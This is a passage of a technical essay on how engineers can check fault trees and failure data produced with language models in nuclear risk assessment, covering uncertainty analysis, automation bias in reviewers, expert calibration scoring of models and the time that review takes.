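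The engineer should check the logic in both directions. For the cut set {V1, V2}, the engineer finds both valves on the piping diagram and confirms that either one can contain the hazard alone. The engineer then goes through the diagram and asks which cut set each component belongs to. This second check finds omissions. For example, the diagram may show a single air line to both valves. If the valves need air to close, and the supply is unavailable with a probability of 1E-4, including this failure more than triples the top event probability, to 1.45E-4.

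Recalculating is the easiest step. A second solver should give the same total, and the engineer can vary the cut-off, as the NRC guide suggests. With a cut-off of 1E-6, the solver keeps only the valve pair and the total is 4.5% too low. At 1E-9, it drops only the three cut sets that include the relay, and the total stays the same to four significant figures. Asking the language model to approve its own tree would add very little, as the EDF researchers found with Copilot.

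### Common causes and uncertainty

Three failures are few, so the valve rate is uncertain. The usual 90% confidence interval for three failures in two million hours runs from 4.1E-7 to 3.9E-6 per hour. A lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, is a reasonable approximation. It has a median of 1.5E-6 here, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate is more than three times as high. Its spread is

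σ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668

The NRC guide asks for core damage frequencies as mean values, and the mean is a sensible choice for the safety function too. Both valves are of the same type, so they have the same unknown failure rate. With q₀ = 6.553E-3 as the median failure probability of a valve, the mean probability for the pair is therefore

q₀² × exp(2σ²) = 4.294E-5 × 2.44 = 1.05E-4

Adding the detection side gives 1.07E-4, just outside level 4. This holds even if the valves share no causes of failure at all.

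If a program mistakenly treats the two valves' rates as separate unknowns, the factor is only exp(σ²) = 1.56, the total is 6.9E-5, and the function appears to be in level 4. A reviewer should therefore check both the distribution entered and how the solver handles identical components.

Common causes matter even more. Ottermo and colleagues base their common cause figures on a field study of some 12,000 maintenance notifications, and an engineer could look up a suitable value there. The table uses three illustrative values and keeps the detection side fixed:

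| Valve failures with a common cause | Mean probability | Chance of exceeding 1E-4 | Chance of exceeding 1E-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07E-4 | 27% | 1% |
| 5% | 5.1E-4 | 97% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1E-4 | Over 99% | 30% |

The company should give up on level 4. Level 3 is realistic, but if a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the function has a 30% chance of not reaching it. Testing the valves every six months would reduce that chance to about 6%. The original figure of 4.497E-5 would not have shown any of this, although the solver calculated it correctly.

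These distributions cover uncertainty about the numbers in the tree, but not the possibility that the tree is wrong. To check the tree, a second analyst should build the critical part, here the valves and everything they depend on, without seeing the model's version. Comparing the two lists of cut sets then shows where they differ. The second analyst should also visit the plant and talk to the crews, because two versions based on the same incomplete diagram can agree and still leave out the same air line.

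### Failure data from event reports

A language model can help with data without recalling any failure rates. Someone has to read plants' large archives of event reports and maintenance records to find out what failed and why. In *Failure Event Mining With Fine-Tuned Large Language Model*, Zhang, Sohag and colleagues (2026) automated part of this reading for US nuclear plants. One program identifies passages that describe a cause, and a specially trained language model then extracts pairs of causes and effects. They trained and tested both on reports that people had labelled.

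Knowing the causes of failures helps analysts find dependence between them, even though it doesn't give failure rates. If several reports trace failures of different valves to the same batch of seals, the fault tree needs a common cause event.

For a failure rate, one needs the number of failures and the number of operating hours. A language model could count the failures in the reports. The hours have to come from elsewhere, since nobody writes an event report about a valve that worked. The count will also contain errors, but people can measure them by classifying a sample of the records themselves. Suppose that the model flags 40 valve failures. If 90% of the flagged records really are valve failures, and the model finds 80% of all the valve failures in the sample, the corrected number is

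40 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 45

The original count was 11% too low, which is a small error compared with the factor of 100 between published rates for high-voltage transformers. A reviewer can also open each of the 40 records. The NRC is working with the French and German regulators on a framework for this kind of language processing. It is contributing the work on event reports and intends to keep expert judgement in the process.

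### Scoring a language model as an expert

Some inputs have no records at all. Analysts then ask experts, and the classical model of Roger Cooke, which Yang and colleagues used for their railway study, could in principle score a language model in the same way. The calibration score from the seed questions is one of two factors in an expert's weight. According to Yang and colleagues, the weight is proportional to

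calibration score × information score

The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It compares an expert's ranges with the whole span of the experts' answers, extended by 10% at each end. Because it uses logarithms, halving the width of every range raises the score by only about 0.6. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of a thousand, so an expert can't make up for wrong answers by giving narrow ranges. The method also tests different minimum calibration scores, drops experts who score below each one, and keeps the minimum that gives the combined answer the best score.

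A company could test a language model with seed questions from its own unpublished maintenance records, such as how many of its pumps failed to start last year. Suppose the model answers 20 of them. Four true answers fall below its ranges, five fall above, six lie between the low and middle values, and five lie between the middle and high values. The ranges should have contained about 18 of the answers but contain only 11. The mismatch is 0.41 and the calibration score is 0.0009, a score low enough that it would normally exclude a human expert.

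Several details would need care:

- **Memory.** A language model may have read published seed answers, like those in the railway study, in training. Its good score would then tell us nothing about questions without a published answer.
- **Number of questions.** A model can answer hundreds of seed questions, but more questions make the test stricter. With nine questions, someone whose ranges contain every true answer can still score 0.57. With 90 questions and the same pattern of answers, the score is 0.00016, because about nine answers should have fallen outside. The human experts and the model therefore have to answer the same questions.
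- **Copies.** Five personas on one model are not five experts. If each entered the calculation separately with the same score, the model would have five times the weight it deserves.
- **Updates.** A new version of the model has to answer the questions again.

A good score on the seed questions would be evidence that a model's estimates are reliable. But these questions need observed answers, so they will mostly concern fairly common failures. A model, like a human expert, could do well on pumps that fail once in a hundred starts and badly on a tank that ruptures once in a million years.

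### Keeping reviewers alert

Almost every check so far depends on a person noticing mistakes, and the evidence on automation bias gives reason to doubt that people will do so reliably. Stein distinguishes between following a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence and overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The second error is particularly relevant to events missing from a fault tree.

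People can rely too much on automation even when they intend not to. In one set of cockpit simulations, pilots who had said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert went on to do so. In another experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed, perhaps because each member relied on the others. People made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable for the result.

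Most of this evidence comes from medicine and aviation, where decisions take seconds or minutes. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear reviews is limited. Reviewers of a risk assessment have months, which should help, but they also have time to get used to a tool that is usually right. If 95% of a model's fault trees are correct, a reviewer may stop checking closely before reaching a wrong one.

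For conclusions that matter to safety, the paper recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output. It also recommends occasional work without AI, to maintain skills, and tests in which someone secretly inserts errors. These tests need to be fairly large, since a reviewer who catches all 20 of 20 inserted errors could still be missing up to about 14% of errors. The inserted errors should resemble real ones, such as a missing air line, and not just be typing mistakes.

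### Forcing the model to show gaps

Reviewing is easier if the model's fluent text can't obscure missing evidence. For human reliability analysis, Hildebrandt proposes replacing a general request with a fixed series of steps, each with a kind of contract. The contract specifies what information must be available before the step begins, which sources the model may use, what it must produce, when it must stop, and who must approve the result.

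An analysis might cover an operator who has to recognise a steam generator tube rupture. The method's manual can define "time pressure", but it can't show how many people are in that control room. Under the contract, the model may not infer the staffing from the manual. It must label the staffing claim as unsupported and request the plant document. It also may not prepare a probability while such assumptions remain unstated.

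The same idea would work for fault trees. Each gate could require a reference to a drawing and each failure rate a reference to a record, and a program could block the tree from going to the solver if any reference were missing. Hildebrandt also suggests testing the instructions on cases where a necessary document has been deliberately left out, so that the correct response is to report the gap.

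This proposal has no test results. A program can check that a reference exists, but not whether the drawing supports the gate. A completed form can also look convincing when its evidence is weak. The paper therefore leaves the final decision to a human analyst.

### A tool that analyses itself

Tetteh and colleagues point out that engineers use language models to analyse aircraft and medical pumps, but rarely analyse the tool itself. Their own tool uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe instructions and interactions between parts of a system, which does not calculate probabilities. A conventional program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the language model has to fill each slot or give a reason why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, although it can still leave out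 a controller at the start.

The researchers then ran the tool on a description of itself. They had already derived eight principles for governing such tools, including logging every call and recording the model's version, as well as 21 principles for the analysis. They wanted to see how many would turn up in the tool's self-analysis:

| Models | Analysis principles (of 21) | Governance principles (of 8) |
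|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 3 |

The stronger pair also found all eight governance principles for a second tool, a code reviewer whose description never mentioned logging or version control. Capable models can evidently list many general weaknesses of AI tools. But the scoring program searched for keywords, so it measured whether the analysis mentioned a topic, not whether the analysis was right.

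The keyword scores were also unstable. An early run suggested that the governance principles appeared in full only when the model received the complete set of rules, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with fixed settings. The weaker pair then mentioned six of the eight principles with no rules and three with the complete set. These results, which Tetteh and colleagues report openly, are a good reason not to accept a tool on the basis of one impressive run.

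A separate experiment gave the model 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented references. Adding the 21 analysis principles to its instructions raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Specific rules are therefore worth writing, at least for the kinds of mistake in this test.

None of this shows that a tool can find an incorrect gate in a particular fault tree. A company can use self-analysis to decide which safeguards to build, but it still needs somebody else to check the results. In the study, for example, one model gave incomplete answers for eight slots, and the tool recorded them as "N/A". A reader could learn this from the log, but one who sees only the finished analysis might conclude that those eight hazards don't exist.

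### The time that checking takes

These checks may take as long as doing the work by hand, and the time AI saves can look greater than it is. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes a US government demonstration in which an AI tool wrote a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. A team would normally need four to six weeks. But an expert who reviewed the chapter compared it to a "Revision 0 document", or first draft, and the comparison of times leaves out the work needed to finalise it.

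Nuclear Engineering International reports plans for an AI agent that would compare licensing documents with NRC guidance. This could save time on formal requirements, but an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the writer. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* rejects the whole approach, arguing that generative AI makes licensing mistakes more likely. That argument is more persuasive for hundreds of pages of text than for a fault tree, where a solver can show which parts matter most.

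The checking effort can then follow each cut set's contribution. For Jahanian's function, one can also calculate how far too low each probability would have to be for the true top event probability to be double the stated one:

| Basic event | Share of the total from its cut sets | Error needed to double the total |
|---|---|---|
| Both valves | 95% | 1.4 times |
| Sensor S3 | 4.5% | 23 times |
| Sensor S1 or S2 | 1.7% each | 60 times |
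| Logic solver L1 | 1.1% | 93 times |
| Relay R1 | 0.002% | About 40,000 times |

The valves warrant days of work, including a search for common causes of failure. For the relay, an engineer only needs to establish that it is unavailable less than 1% of the time, which would probably take a few minutes. Similarly, Stein would reserve independent reviews for cases where an undetected error would be serious enough to justify the cost.

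This approach can't reveal events that the model left out, because the contributions come from the model's own tree. Analysts should therefore use some of the time saved on the relay to look for missing events, starting with any single event that could disable the whole function. Such an event would need a probability of only 5.5E-5 to push the original figure out of level 4. This would happen if a crew bypassed the function and forgot to restore it for 29 minutes a year.
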